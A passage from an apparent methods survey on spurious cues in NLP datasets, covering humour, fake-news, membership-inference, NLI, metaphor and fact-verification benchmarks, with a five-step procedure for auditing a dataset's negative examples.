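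Questions alone could not have produced such a score, because they are about equally common in both classes. The questions in the two classes differ in whether the text ends with a full stop. The joke "What is the least spoken language in the World? Sign Language" has none, while the non-joke "Who was the first president of the United States? George Washington." has one. Both appear as examples in the 2020 paper, where the difference is easy to overlook.

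An accidental comparison supports this explanation. When Inácio and colleagues rebuilt the older word-based classifier, its F1 was .964 instead of .75. They think the original software discarded punctuation and theirs kept it. But they also selected the words differently and made a new test split, and the original classifier had reached .89 in cross-validation, so punctuation may not account for the whole gap.

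But in an early experiment, removing or standardising punctuation lowered BERTimbau's F1 by only about four points, to roughly .96, so other cues were useful too. The model may have recognised some humour or used other differences between the sources, such as topic and vocabulary. Fixing the cue that an explanation method ranks highest therefore doesn't show that the rest of the dataset is sound.

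### Puns and their edited versions

The follow-up corpus, *Puntuguese* (Inácio, Wick-Pedro and colleagues, 2024), makes its negatives by editing its own puns instead of taking them from a separate source. It contains 4,903 Portuguese puns, most of them from a Brazilian pun competition on YouTube. Eighteen fluent speakers removed the humour from the puns with as few changes as possible, while keeping the text sensible. About 4,300 puns needed only one edit. One pun is a question about the most popular dessert in Russia, with the answer "O Putin flan". The edited version replaces "Putin" with "pudim", the Portuguese word for pudding.

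BERTimbau's F1 fell to .689. With classes of equal size, labeling every text humorous would give an F1 of .667, so the model may have learned very little. Its accuracy would be .69 if precision and recall were equal, but could be as low as .55 if it labeled nearly every text humorous.

The drop from .996 to .689 fits the view that the old score came mostly from differences between sources. But the experiment changed the positives as well as the negatives. The old corpus contained satirical headlines and many kinds of joke, whereas the new one contains only puns, which may be harder to recognise whatever the negatives are. Most of the new texts are also in Brazilian rather than European Portuguese. That probably helped BERTimbau, which was trained on Brazilian text and scored .718 on the Brazilian puns and .536 on the European ones. Measuring the effect of the negatives alone would require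 pairing the same jokes with both kinds of negative.

Some of the edited jokes labeled as negatives may also still be funny, because one person edited each joke and nobody else rated how funny the result was. Inácio and colleagues say they can be more confident that the edited texts are not puns than that nobody would find them funny.

The word-based classifier's F1 fell from .964 to .179, far below what guessing would give, and the paper does not explain why. One possible reason is that test sentences had near-twins with the opposite label in the training set, a problem that may also have affected HYPO. The paper doesn't mention keeping each pair in the same split. If pairs were separated, the .689 may also be too low.

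Editing removes differences between sources but can create new cues. Many of the puns depend on invented words or names, such as "Semsunga" for Samsung, and the edits usually replace these with real ones. A classifier could do better than chance by flagging unfamiliar words, without understanding the pun. In a preliminary SHAP analysis, no single word or punctuation mark dominated the model's predictions. This suggests that the full-stop problem is gone, but the classifier could still be relying on invented words in general.

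### Real and fake news

In September 2026, Verma audited one of the most widely used corpora for fake news detection, on which published accuracies often exceed 99%. The corpus has 21,417 Reuters articles and 23,481 articles from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. The articles were therefore labeled by publisher, without anyone having to check whether each one was true.

A classifier given only the "subject" field had an F1 of 1.000. Every real article has the subject "politicsNews" or "worldnews", and the fake articles use six other values. Also, 2,926 fake articles are dated outside the period that the real ones cover.

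Removing the obvious cues made little difference. Verma discarded the subject and date, deleted the name Reuters and removed duplicate articles. Because of the duplicates, 19% of the test articles had also been in the training set. The F1 of a simple word-based classifier fell only from .994 to .981. The classifier reached .933 with 543 training articles, and with the full training set it still reached .926 after Verma removed the 1,000 individual words it relied on most. Those words included "said" and the names of weekdays for real news, and "video" and "getty", from photo credits, for fake news. The remaining signal was the general style of a news agency or a website, which a short list of deletions cannot remove.

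Verma then trained and tested on different subjects. The training set had Reuters articles about US politics and fake articles from three categories, and the test set had Reuters world news and fake articles from the other three. The best simple classifier's F1 fell from .991 on a random split to .807.

Part of that fall comes from the change in class proportions. Fake articles made up 46% of the random test set but only 12% of the new one, which by itself lowers precision. When Verma randomly removed real articles to restore the original proportions, F1 rose to .943. By this calculation, the change in proportions accounts for .136 of the .184 lost, or 74%.

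That percentage depends on which change one considers first. The published precision and recall imply that the classifier wrongly flagged about 0.6% of real articles in the random test set and 5.5% in the new one. With the original error rates, the new class proportions would have lowered F1 only to about .97, which accounts for a tenth of the total loss. A split by date supports this estimate, since F1 was still .977 on a test set that was 11% fake. The changed proportions lowered F1 so much in the subject split mainly because the false alarm rate had risen nearly tenfold.

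The date split also shows why testing on later articles can be misleading. The publishers' styles barely changed over the period, so the classifier could still use them to label the later articles.

A stronger model relied on the shortcut even more. DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, scored .999 on the random split and .259 on new subjects, where it called about 77% of the real articles fake. With the original class proportions restored, its F1 was still only .689, compared with .943 for the simple classifier. Its F1 was .9995 on validation data, which was held back from the training subjects to choose between versions of the model, so a developer following the usual procedure would have seen no sign of the problem. The drop on new subjects occurred in all five training runs, although Verma tested only one stronger model and one way of training it.

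Finally, Verma tested the classifiers on the 1,267 political statements in the test set of LIAR, a dataset with labels from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. None was as accurate as a rule that labeled every statement real. The statements average 18 words, compared with about 415 for the news articles, so the change in length may explain part of the failure. Even so, a score of .99 on the original corpus is almost no evidence that a classifier can judge truth.

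### Testing whether a text was in the training data

Membership inference is the task of deciding whether a text was in a language model's training data. People use it to check whether a model was trained on copyrighted material or test questions. The positives are texts from the training data, called members, and the negatives are texts from outside it, called non-members. Most methods use the probability the model assigns to a text, which should be higher if the model was trained on it.

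Few companies publish their training data, so researchers often choose non-members by date. The WikiMIA benchmark takes members from Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 and non-members from pages about events after the start of 2023. A model trained between those dates cannot have seen the later pages. But anyone can separate the two groups without the model, by looking for recent dates.

In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) tested eight such datasets with "blind" classifiers, which see the text but never query the model. These are a kind of partial-input baseline, because membership depends on what the model was trained on and the text alone should not reveal it. Percentages in the table are the share of members found when the method wrongly flags 5% of non-members for WikiMIA, or 1% for the others. AUC is the probability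 that a random member scores higher than a random non-member, so .5 is chance.

| Dataset | Non-members | Best published method | Blind classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | pages from 2023 or later | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA | books from 2023 or later | AUC .880 | AUC .914 |
| Temporal Wiki | later articles | AUC .796 | AUC .799 |
| Temporal arXiv | later research papers | AUC .745 | AUC .753 |
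| arXiv, all earlier papers | papers from the next month | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| arXiv, one month each | papers from the next month | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| LAION-MI | image captions translated into English | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| Gutenberg | books added to the website later | 18.8% | 55.1% |

A rule that checked only the latest date in each WikiMIA text found 52.3% of the members, more than the best published method. Some of the other gaps are tiny, and Das and colleagues had to rebuild three datasets that were not public. On BookMIA, the blind classifier's AUC fell to .803, below the published .880, when its training and test data shared no authors. If a classifier without access to the model can do about as well as a published method, a high score is not evidence that the method has extracted anything from the model. However, these results don't prove that the published methods detect dates instead of membership.

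Attempts to control for date left other cues. The Gutenberg dataset restricts both classes to books published between 1850 and 1910, but the website added the non-members later, after changing some preface links from ".htm" to ".html". Narrowing the date gap between the two classes of research papers to one month helped a lot, but papers from March 2023 were still about 25 times as likely to mention "GPT-4" or a conference template as those from February. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) adds that this method works only for sources that publish regularly and change slowly.

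A newer date range does not fix the problem either. WikiMIA-24 uses a later cutoff date but collects its texts in the same way, so it probably has the same flaw, as *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) acknowledges.

### Newer membership benchmarks

Das and colleagues recommended taking members and non-members at random from one collection. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) do this in *CheckMIABench*, using models whose developers published both the order of the training data and checkpoints saved during training. For a given checkpoint, the members are texts the model had already trained on, and the non-members are texts it had not yet reached. The developers had shuffled the texts before training, so the two groups do not differ in age or source.

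Blind classifiers performed at chance on this benchmark for the Pythia models, with AUCs between .490 and .505. Six published membership methods also performed at chance, with AUCs from .487 to .513 on models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues note that a method that trains many comparison models, which takes much more computation, has succeeded elsewhere, so their result doesn't show that membership is undetectable.

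Cleaning the data can make the classes differ again. Suppose a collection contains two copies of a rare document. Deduplication removes one copy if both end up in the training set, but both remain if they end up among the non-members and the researcher only removes non-members that match the training data. Repeated documents then become more common among the non-members. In one earlier benchmark built this way, a blind classifier reached an AUC of .86 on some parts of the data. Removing duplicates from the whole collection before splitting it prevents this problem.

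In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) matched the classes instead. For each of nine kinds of text, they chose members with nearly the same vocabulary and total length as the non-members and, where the data allowed, similar dates and quality scores. A blind word-based classifier had an average AUC of .50. The best membership methods still averaged .68, so the matching had not removed all the real signal. Most of that signal came from purpose-built maths problems, on which the methods that worked reasonably well overall had an average AUC of .86, compared with .59 on everything else.

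The blind classifier only counted words, so it could have missed differences in word order or format. Shi and colleagues also discarded non-members that shared many 13-word sequences with the training data. Filtering only the non-members could introduce the kind of difference that *CheckMIABench* describes, though the blind classifier's result shows no sign of such a difference in vocabulary.

They then replaced the matched members with randomly chosen ones and kept the same non-members. AUCs changed by up to .42, some rising and others falling. On web pages about mathematics, the mismatch raised the AUC by .29 for a method based on the model's probabilities and lowered it by .31 for a method that also uses how well the text compresses. Negatives from a different source can therefore make a useful method look worse than a useless one, and subtracting a fixed amount from every AUC would not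 correct the ranking.

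## Auditing a negative class before it is used

Researchers found most of the artifacts described so far only after other people had trained models on the data. A dataset builder can look for them before release in five steps, which begin with simple counts and end with checks on a trained model. Each step can catch problems that the others miss, so all five are worth running even if the early ones find nothing.

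### Step 1: compare length, punctuation and source

The builder first tabulates the surface properties of each class: number of words, final punctuation, question marks, capital letters, date, source and writer. Averages are not enough because two classes can have the same average length even when one has far more very short and very long texts.

Length can also help a classifier guess the label, as it does in SNLI, a natural language inference (NLI) dataset. Each SNLI example has two sentences, a premise followed by a hypothesis, and is labeled entailment (the hypothesis follows from the premise), contradiction or neutral. Gururangan and colleagues found that about half of the hypotheses with 12 or more words were neutral and about half of those with five or fewer were entailments, compared with the third expected if length were unrelated to label. They suggest that workers wrote many entailments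 by deleting words from the premise.

The builder should also reread the instructions given to writers. SNLI's guidelines included an example in which "There are animals outdoors" followed from a premise about two dogs in a field. In the finished dataset, "outdoors" and "animal" were both among the five words most closely associated with entailment.

These checks are easy enough to run on any new dataset. *Transforming Question Answering Datasets Into Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2018) repeated the word and length comparisons on its own data. Negation words no longer indicated non-entailment, and length had little or no relation to the label.

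If every negative comes from one source and every positive from another, as in the fake news corpus, the audit can stop here. No later step can separate the label from the source, so the builder needs new negatives.

### Step 2: test single cues

The next step is to look for individual words or other yes-or-no properties that are linked to the label. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, propose a standard test for this. Take the n texts that have the cue, and let p be the share of them that are positive. (In the earlier accuracy formula, p was the reverse, the share of positives that have the cue.) Let p0 be the share expected if the cue and the label were unrelated, which is .5 for two classes of equal size. Then

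z = (p − p0) / √(p0(1 − p0) / n)

The denominator is the typical size of chance variation in p, so z measures how many times larger the observed difference is.

HYPO has 622 metaphorical sentences, of which 515 are hyperboles, so p is .828. The denominator is √(.25/622), or .0200, and z is .328/.0200, or about 16.4. Chance would almost never produce a value above 5. The test treats sentences as independent, although each paraphrase comes from a hyperbole. Accounting for this pairing could only raise z here, to at most about 20, because pairs in which both sentences are metaphorical would drop out of the count.

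Anyone who tests thousands of words will find some with a high z by chance. Gardner and colleagues tested 28,000 words in SNLI and used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. At a level of .01, a word then needs a z of about 5 to pass. Many more words passed than earlier work had reported, including common ones such as "for" and "to", which appear slightly too often in neutral hypotheses. Gururangan and colleagues had ranked words by pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more often a word and a label occur together than they would by chance. That ranking favours words strongly linked to one label and can miss common words with weaker links.

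A high z is evidence that a link exists, but not that the link is useful to a classifier. In LCC, where metaphor is the target label, 615 of the 759 hyperbolic sentences are metaphors. This gives a z of about 16.9, slightly higher than HYPO's. But so few sentences in LCC are hyperbolic that a rule based on hyperbole would be right only 56% of the time, compared with 79% for the metaphor rule in HYPO. The builder should report z together with the accuracy of a rule that uses only the cue.

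Gardner and colleagues also explain why collecting more data doesn't help. Suppose a cue is equally common in both classes at first, but the dataset's makers reject a negative that contains it with probability r. For every 100 positives with the cue, 100(1 − r) negatives with it remain, so the positive share is 1/(2 − r). In HYPO, the share of .828 corresponds to an r of .79, as if someone had rejected 79% of the metaphorical negatives. The positive share stays the same as the dataset grows, but the share needed for significance falls. With a threshold of 5, a cue found in 100 texts is significant only if at least 75% of them belong to one class, while 52.5% is enough for a cue found in 10,000 texts.

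### Which cues are legitimate

Gardner and colleagues argue that in a language understanding task, no single feature should carry any information about the label, which is a much stronger claim than the test requires. "Amazing" usually appears in favourable film reviews, but a reviewer can negate it or use it sarcastically, and someone who understands English works out the meaning from the whole sentence. They accept that the word is useful if the goal is only to sort reviews accurately, but they object to using such data as evidence that a model understands how people express opinions.

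Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replies that these correlations are not all alike. In "the pizza was amazing", both "pizza" and "amazing" may be associated with praise if the reviewers like pizza. Replacing "the pizza" with "the movie" leaves the opinion unchanged, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. The link between "pizza" and praise would also disappear among reviewers who dislike pizza, while it is hard to imagine reviewers who use "amazing" as an insult. Eisenstein also uses a small artificial grammar to show that data could rarely meet the stricter standard. The adjectives and negations in that grammar are both uninformative only if writers use negation exactly half the time in both favourable and unfavourable reviews.

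*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) adds that in many language tasks the label does depend on features that researchers call spurious. In those tasks, it is wrong to require that a model's answer stay the same when such a feature changes, or that the feature be uninformative.

Eisenstein's argument is a better guide for a dataset builder than the z test, which would flag many cues in any realistic dataset. The builder can change each flagged cue alone and see whether the correct label changes. Adding a full stop to a joke leaves it a joke, so a link between full stops and the label is an artifact. Changing "marathon" to "very long run" removes the exaggeration from the sentence about the morning jog, so "marathon" is legitimate evidence there, although the dataset still needs examples about literal marathons to show that the word alone isn't enough. Metaphor is a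 co-occurring feature, because a writer can drop it and keep the exaggeration, as in "Her morning jog took three weeks".

Testing words one at a time can also miss cues made of several words. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, give a training set of four phrases: "very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word appears once with each label, so z is zero for every word. A model can still memorise the four pairs without learning what "not" does, and it will then label "not very good" positive because it contains "very good". The builder can also test common word pairs, but the number of combinations grows too quickly to test them all.

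### Step 3: train a classifier on part of the input

A partial-input baseline tests many cues at once. The builder removes information that the task should require from every training and test example, trains a new classifier on what is left, and compares its score with that of always choosing the most common label. If the classifier does much better, the remaining input contains cues that predict some of the labels.

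The method became widely known through hypothesis-only baselines for NLI, in which the classifier never sees the premise. Gururangan and colleagues used them on SNLI and MultiNLI. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) tried them on ten datasets in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* and beat the majority label on six. The relative gains over the majority label were largest on the two datasets for which people had written hypotheses to fit a given label. On SNLI, accuracy was 69.0%, compared with 34.3% for the majority label. Writing hypotheses to fit a label was not the only cause, since the hypothesis-only model also reached 86.6% on a dataset generated automatically from existing annotations. The best published result on that dataset for models that saw both sentences was 80.6%.

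The baseline failed only on the four smallest datasets, which had 10,000 examples or fewer. The classifier may have had too little data to learn their cues. One of the four, SICK, is known to have artifacts. Gururangan and colleagues cite earlier work which found that negation and shared words were highly predictive of its labels. HYPO has only about 1,400 sentences in each of its two versions, so a failed baseline there would be weak evidence that the data is clean.

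A baseline can also fail because the cue is split between two parts of the input. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, demonstrate this by adding one code word to each premise and another to each hypothesis in SNLI. The code words work as follows:

| Code word in the premise | B in the hypothesis | D in the hypothesis | F in the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
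| A | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| C | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| E | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Each code word occurs with all three labels, so neither half of an example reveals the label by itself. A model given both halves can still label every example correctly by looking up the pair of code words, without using the meaning of either sentence.

They found a weaker version of this in the real data. A BERT classifier given only the hypothesis was right 70.1% of the time. Adding just the last noun of the premise raised this to 74.6%, a gain equal to 15% of the examples the first classifier got wrong. The noun "camera" helped the second classifier label "The young boy is crying" a contradiction, because children near cameras in SNLI are usually smiling. Some of this may be ordinary knowledge about photographs, but it's not the reasoning the task was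 supposed to test.

### Hiding the expression or its context

In figurative-language data, the natural parts are the expression that might be figurative and the words around it. *Construction Artifacts in Metaphor Identification Datasets* (Boisson, Espinosa-Anke and Camacho-Collados, 2023) applied the method to more than 20 collections of metaphors and idioms, training BERT on three kinds of input. For the sentence "The latest developments move us closer to a dark age", the full model received the whole sentence with "dark" marked as the expression to judge. A second model received only "dark", and a third received the sentence with "dark" hidden.

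They also varied how they split the data. A random split can put the same expression in both the training and test sets, so a model can memorise that the expression is usually metaphorical. A lexical split keeps each expression in only one set. The table shows macro-F1, the plain average of the two classes' F1 scores, in percent. "Original" means the split supplied with the dataset.

| Dataset | Split | Full input | Expression only | Expression hidden |
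|---|---|---|---|---|
| TroFi (verbs) | original | 75.8 | 56.7 | 74.4 |
| TroFi | random | 88.3 | 70.2 | 84.3 |
| TroFi | lexical | 81.2 | 55.8 | 77.3 |
| PIE (idioms) | original | 88.8 | 91.1 | 81.0 |
| PIE | random | 94.9 | 94.3 | 86.2 |
| PIE | lexical | 87.1 | 87.5 | 74.5 |
| MAGPIE (idioms) | random | 94.8 | 91.1 | 81.2 |
| MAGPIE | lexical | 87.7 | 79.9 | 78.4 |
| Cardillo verbs | random | 83.8 | 41.9 | 82.6 |
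| Cardillo verbs | lexical | 86.0 | 47.1 | 82.1 |

On PIE, a small idiom corpus unrelated to PIE-English, a model given only the expression did at least as well as one given the whole sentence in two of the three splits. This is surprising because the same phrase can be an idiom in one sentence and literal in another. Memorising expressions explains part of the score on MAGPIE, where the expression-only model lost 11 points when the test expressions were new, but it can't explain most of the score on PIE, where that model still reached 87.5 on new expressions. Something about the form of the phrases must predict the label, and the paper doesn't identify it.

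TroFi's literal and metaphorical sentences use the same 50 verbs, so the verb alone is a poor guide to the label. Yet hiding the verb lowered BERT's score by only 1.4 points in the original split. Using the same verbs in both classes therefore doesn't stop a classifier from succeeding on context alone. Some of this success may be legitimate, because BERT was trained to fill in hidden words and may sometimes guess the missing verb from the rest of the sentence. Boisson and colleagues suggest having people attempt the same tasks with the same information removed, which would help to separate fair inference from reliance on artifacts.

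The Cardillo dataset uses each expression once as a metaphor and once literally, and a random split often puts one use in the training set and the other in the test set. Separating these pairs probably caused the below-chance score in the random split, the same problem suspected earlier in HYPO.

Boisson and colleagues then built a dataset to avoid these problems. They started with the VU Amsterdam Metaphor Corpus, whose annotators had considered every word of its documents. For the negatives, they chose literal uses of expressions that also occurred as metaphors in the corpus. When they could not find the same words, they used other forms of those words and, as a last resort, phrases with the same parts of speech.

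| Sample from the Amsterdam corpus | Split | Full input | Expression only | Expression hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier sample | random | 75.5 | 77.4 | 62.8 |
| Earlier sample | lexical | 74.0 | 74.4 | 58.6 |
| Matched sample | random | 85.4 | 63.3 | 75.9 |
| Matched sample | lexical | 82.0 | 64.5 | 72.4 |

With matching, the full model beat the better of the two baselines by about 9.5 points in both splits. (The paper gives "over 10 points", which fits only the relative difference.) In the earlier sample, a model that saw only the expression had done slightly better than one that saw the full sentence. The matched sample is also more than twice as large, so matching may not account for the whole gain. The score with the expression hidden is still high, at 75.9, and one reason may be that a random split can put examples from the same sentence in both the training and test sets.

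### Step 4: label a sample for co-occurring features

The first three steps can't measure a property that nobody has labelled. The builder should therefore choose a few features that are likely to occur with the target label, such as metaphor, strong emotion and humour in a hyperbole dataset, and have people label a random sample from each class for those features. The annotators should see the two classes mixed, with the class labels hidden. Otherwise, they may look harder for metaphors in sentences they know to be hyperbolic.

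A small sample is enough to find a strong cue. The true difference in metaphor rates between the classes of HYPO is 58 percentage points, and an estimate from 100 sentences per class would usually be within 11 points of it. A weaker cue needs a larger sample. In LCC, the difference in hyperbole rates is 12 points, and 100 sentences per class would leave an uncertainty of about 8 points.

The annotators also need a definition that settles the common borderline cases. *A Match Made in Heaven* did not count similes as metaphors, so it labelled "This kind of anger rages like a sea in a storm" hyperbolic but not metaphorical. With a broader definition, both metaphor rates in HYPO would probably be higher, and the difference between them might change too. The paper also asked annotators to mark the words that led to each decision, which exposed differences in how they understood the labels. Having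 two people label every sampled sentence would show how much those differences affect the results.

The same sample can reveal unchecked positives if the annotators also mark the target label. If they find none in 100 negatives, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, which would be a serious problem in a collection where only 2% of sentences are marked positive.

### Step 5: inspect what a trained model relies on

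A successful partial-input baseline shows that a model could ignore the rest of the input, but not that the full model does. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested whether RoBERTa ignores it in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. Their hypothesis-only model was right on 70% of SNLI, and the full model on 91%. They took 300 SNLI examples that a partial-input or simple word-based model had labelled correctly and rewrote each premise so that the correct label changed. For example, the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" contradicted the original premise, in which the girl walks an ox through a green field, but followed from the new one, in which an ox carries her through the Sahara.

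A model that ignored the premise would repeat its old answer on the edited examples and be wrong. The full model was right on about 73% of them, so it was clearly using the premise. But it was right on only 42% of those whose label changed from neutral to entailment. The paper's title somewhat overstates the finding, since the results rule out complete reliance on the hypothesis but not partial reliance.

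Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, automated a similar test and found that results depend on the dataset. They replaced each premise with one from another example chosen at random. Two unrelated sentences should be neutral, so a model that had answered "entailment" or "contradiction" should change its answer. Models trained on MultiNLI changed their answers in only 47% to 82% of cases. On three reading comprehension datasets, models changed their answers more than 95% of the time, even though partial-input baselines beat the majority label by a wider margin on those datasets than on MultiNLI.

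A model that decides by counting shared words would pass the swap test, because random pairs share few words. The test also depends on the new pair being unrelated. When Elazar and colleagues checked 50 swapped pairs from SNLI by hand, only 70% were neutral, because many SNLI sentences describe a man, a woman or a child who could be the same person in both sentences, so they left SNLI out of the study. Adapting the test to hyperbole, for instance by moving a marked expression into another sentence, would need a similar check on a sample.

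Gardner and colleagues tried a simpler method for single words. They gave trained models one word at a time as the entire input, and compared the 50 words with the highest z for a label with the 50 lowest. In a model trained on SNLI, the high-z words raised the average probability of their label by 8 to 15 percentage points. They warn that a model may treat a word differently inside a sentence. LIME and SHAP, used in some of the studies described earlier, measure the influence of words in context, but they don't show whether that influence is legitimate.

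### UNMASK

UNMASK, which Ravuru and Srivastava published in August 2026, automates much of steps 2 and 5. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes patterns that might act as shortcuts. It writes each pattern as a short program that returns true or false for any text, for example by checking whether the hypothesis contains "never". The system runs these programs on 5,000 examples and keeps a pattern only if its link with a label is statistically significant in one part of the data and again in another.

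UNMASK then tests whether a trained classifier uses each pattern. It first checks whether the classifier too often predicts the label associated with the pattern on examples that contain the pattern but have a different correct label. If it does, one language model edits texts to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label, and another checks the edits. UNMASK counts the pattern as a shortcut if the edits lower the classifier's probability for the associated label by more than a small threshold and the drop is statistically significant. In a human audit of 100 accepted edits, 94 had kept the correct label.

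On MultiNLI, the system found known artifacts, including the association of entailment with words shared by the premise and hypothesis, and of contradiction with negation. It also found that the odds of contradiction were ten times as high when the premise contained "always" or "every" and the hypothesis contained "never" or "no". Neither BERT nor RoBERTa relied on this pattern, so a strong correlation in the data is not enough to show that a model uses it.

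In a collection of online comments labelled for toxicity, six of the ten patterns UNMASK found involved words for demographic groups. A model that relies on such words may flag harmless comments merely for mentioning a group. When single words were ranked by pointwise mutual information, the top ten were all insults. Retraining the last layer of BERT on data balanced with UNMASK's patterns raised accuracy on the group with the lowest accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%. With a different correction method, though, the patterns from the word ranking worked better (69.3%, against 66.0% for UNMASK).

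UNMASK found no shortcuts in its sentiment experiment. It identified ten words strongly linked to the label in each of two review datasets, but only 13 of the 20 occurred often enough to test. The edits replaced a word such as "wonderful" while keeping the review favourable, so a model that also associated the replacement with praise would give the same answer. The result therefore suggests that BERT didn't depend on the words tested, not that it ignored words of praise.

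UNMASK can find only patterns that a short program can recognise. It could probably detect the full stops in the Portuguese jokes or the "as ... as" comparisons in hyperboles, but not metaphor, topic or a publisher's style. An edit may also change more than the intended pattern. When several patterns occur in one text, the system usually removes them together, so the measured effect may overstate each pattern's importance.

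The labels from step 4 can fill part of this gap. A builder could train a hyperbole detector on HYPO and compare its false alarm rates on held-out sentences from the 107 metaphorical paraphrases and the 602 literal ones. A much higher rate on the metaphorical ones would suggest that the detector uses metaphor as a cue, though those paraphrases may also be closer to exaggeration in other ways. To separate the two explanations, the builder would have to rewrite the metaphors literally, keeping the statements equally strong, and check whether the false alarms disappear. The result would still apply only to paraphrases, so the builder would need a cross-construction test to see how the detector handles other negatives.

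## Training on one kind of negative and testing on another

A *cross-construction test* involves training a classifier with one kind of negative and testing it with another, while keeping everything else fixed. For example, it can show whether a hyperbole detector trained with literal paraphrases as negatives can handle a sentence about a real marathon.

### The train-by-test matrix

The builder splits one set of positives into training and test parts, keeping all versions of a sentence in the same part, then makes one dataset per construction by adding negatives of that kind, the same number each time. The builder trains one model on each dataset and tests every model on every construction. Five constructions give a matrix of 25 scores, with a row for each kind of training negative and a column for each kind of test negative. Papers usually report only the scores on the diagonal, where the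 training and test negatives are of the same kind. The other scores measure how well a model trained on one kind of negative handles another.

HYPO used paraphrases as negatives in one setting and same-word sentences in the other, with the same kind in training and testing each time. The results can suggest that same-word sentences are harder than paraphrases, but they don't show how a model trained on paraphrases would treat same-word sentences.

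Since every column has the same positives, a given model makes the same mistakes on them in every test. Any difference between two scores in the same row comes from how the model classifies the negatives.

### Five kinds of insufficient evidence

The most complete matrix comes from fact verification. A model reads a claim and some evidence, then decides whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or provides "not enough information" (NEI). The NEI examples are the negatives, and the claims that the evidence supports or refutes are the positives.

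Qiu, Han and Huang (May 2026) introduced a testing protocol called NEI-CAP in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*. They applied it mainly to SciFact, a dataset of expert-written scientific claims with evidence from research abstracts, and made the NEI examples in five ways. The lengths below are averages in tokens (words or pieces of words), partly calculated from the paper's totals.

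| Construction | Evidence shown with the claim | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Placeholder | a fixed marker meaning "no evidence" | 2 |
| Position-biased | sentences from predictable places in a document that don't settle the claim | about 22 |
| Unrelated | a passage about something else | 182 |
| Near-miss | a passage that shares many words with the claim but doesn't settle it | about 225 |
| Cited | a passage from a document cited for the claim, without the deciding sentences | about 212 |
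| (Supported and refuted claims) | evidence that settles the claim | about 266 |

Every test set has 76 supported claims, 40 refuted claims and 61 NEI examples, and only the NEI evidence changes. Qiu and colleagues trained DeBERTa, a successor to BERT, on each construction with three random seeds (starting points for training) and on three mixtures with five seeds. The easy mixture combines the first three constructions, the hard mixture the last two, and the balanced mixture all five.

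The table gives F1 for the NEI label, so it measures how well a model finds the negatives. The last column gives recall on 54 hard cases that people had checked. The bottom row, calculated from the class sizes, gives the score a model would get by always answering NEI.

| Trained on | Placeholder | Position-biased | Unrelated | Near-miss | Cited | Recall, checked cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
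| Placeholder | 1.000 | .947 | .000 | .000 | .000 | .000 |
| Position-biased | 1.000 | 1.000 | .063 | .000 | .000 | .000 |
| Unrelated | .995 | .992 | .995 | .445 | .294 | .216 |
| Near-miss | .725 | .652 | .676 | .675 | .561 | .691 |
| Cited | .768 | .768 | .599 | .508 | .578 | .679 |
| Easy mixture | .989 | .989 | .960 | .379 | .273 | .178 |
| Hard mixture | .754 | .729 | .694 | .662 | .652 | .770 |
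| Balanced mixture | .903 | .903 | .901 | .802 | .803 | .915 |
| Always NEI | .51 | .51 | .51 | .51 | .51 | 1.000 |

The model trained on placeholders scored perfectly on placeholders and zero on related passages. Qiu and colleagues repeated this comparison with five seeds each for DeBERTa, RoBERTa and SciBERT, a version of BERT pretrained on scientific papers. All 15 models scored 1.000 on placeholders and 0.000 on both kinds of related passage, because they never answered NEI on the related passages.

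### What the models learned from easy negatives

This collapse follows from the log-odds identity. If every NEI example in training has the same marker in place of a passage, the probability of a real passage in an NEI example is zero, so an ideal classifier would never answer NEI for a real passage. Training worked as it should, but the data contained no examples of real passages with insufficient evidence.

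The placeholder-trained model scored zero on unrelated passages as well as related ones. But it scored .947 on position-biased evidence, which is very short, so it may have learned that short evidence means NEI.

A second test supports this explanation for DeBERTa. Qiu and colleagues took 114 short passages, averaging 24 tokens, that people had confirmed were insufficient to settle the claims. The passages came from the same documents as the evidence that did settle them. After training on placeholders, DeBERTa recognised 90% of the short passages as insufficient, although it had recognised none of the 54 longer hard cases. RoBERTa recognised about half of the short passages and SciBERT none. The three models had therefore learned different rules, even though all of them scored perfectly on placeholders.

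High recall on these short passages doesn't show that a model can tell insufficient evidence from sufficient evidence either. RoBERTa and SciBERT trained on position-biased evidence correctly labelled all 114 as NEI. But when Qiu and colleagues paired the same claims with sufficient evidence, both models were right less than 1% of the time. They labelled almost everything NEI, presumably because this evidence was also short.

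Training on unrelated passages is a more realistic mistake, and the results are more informative because length explains less of them. The unrelated passages average 182 tokens and the related ones a little over 210. A model trained with unrelated passages as negatives scored .995 on that kind of negative, but .445 on near-misses and .294 on cited passages. It had probably learned to detect a change of topic.

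Training on related passages carried over better to other kinds of negatives, but the model trained on cited passages scored .508 on near-misses, no better than always answering NEI. It scored .768 on both placeholders and position-biased evidence. If it labeled all of those negatives correctly, it wrongly answered NEI for about 37 of the 116 settled claims. In the matched test, its macro-F1 over the three labels was only .386. Training on harder negatives made this model more likely to answer NEI for related passages, but also for passages that settled the claim.

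### The hard cases that people checked

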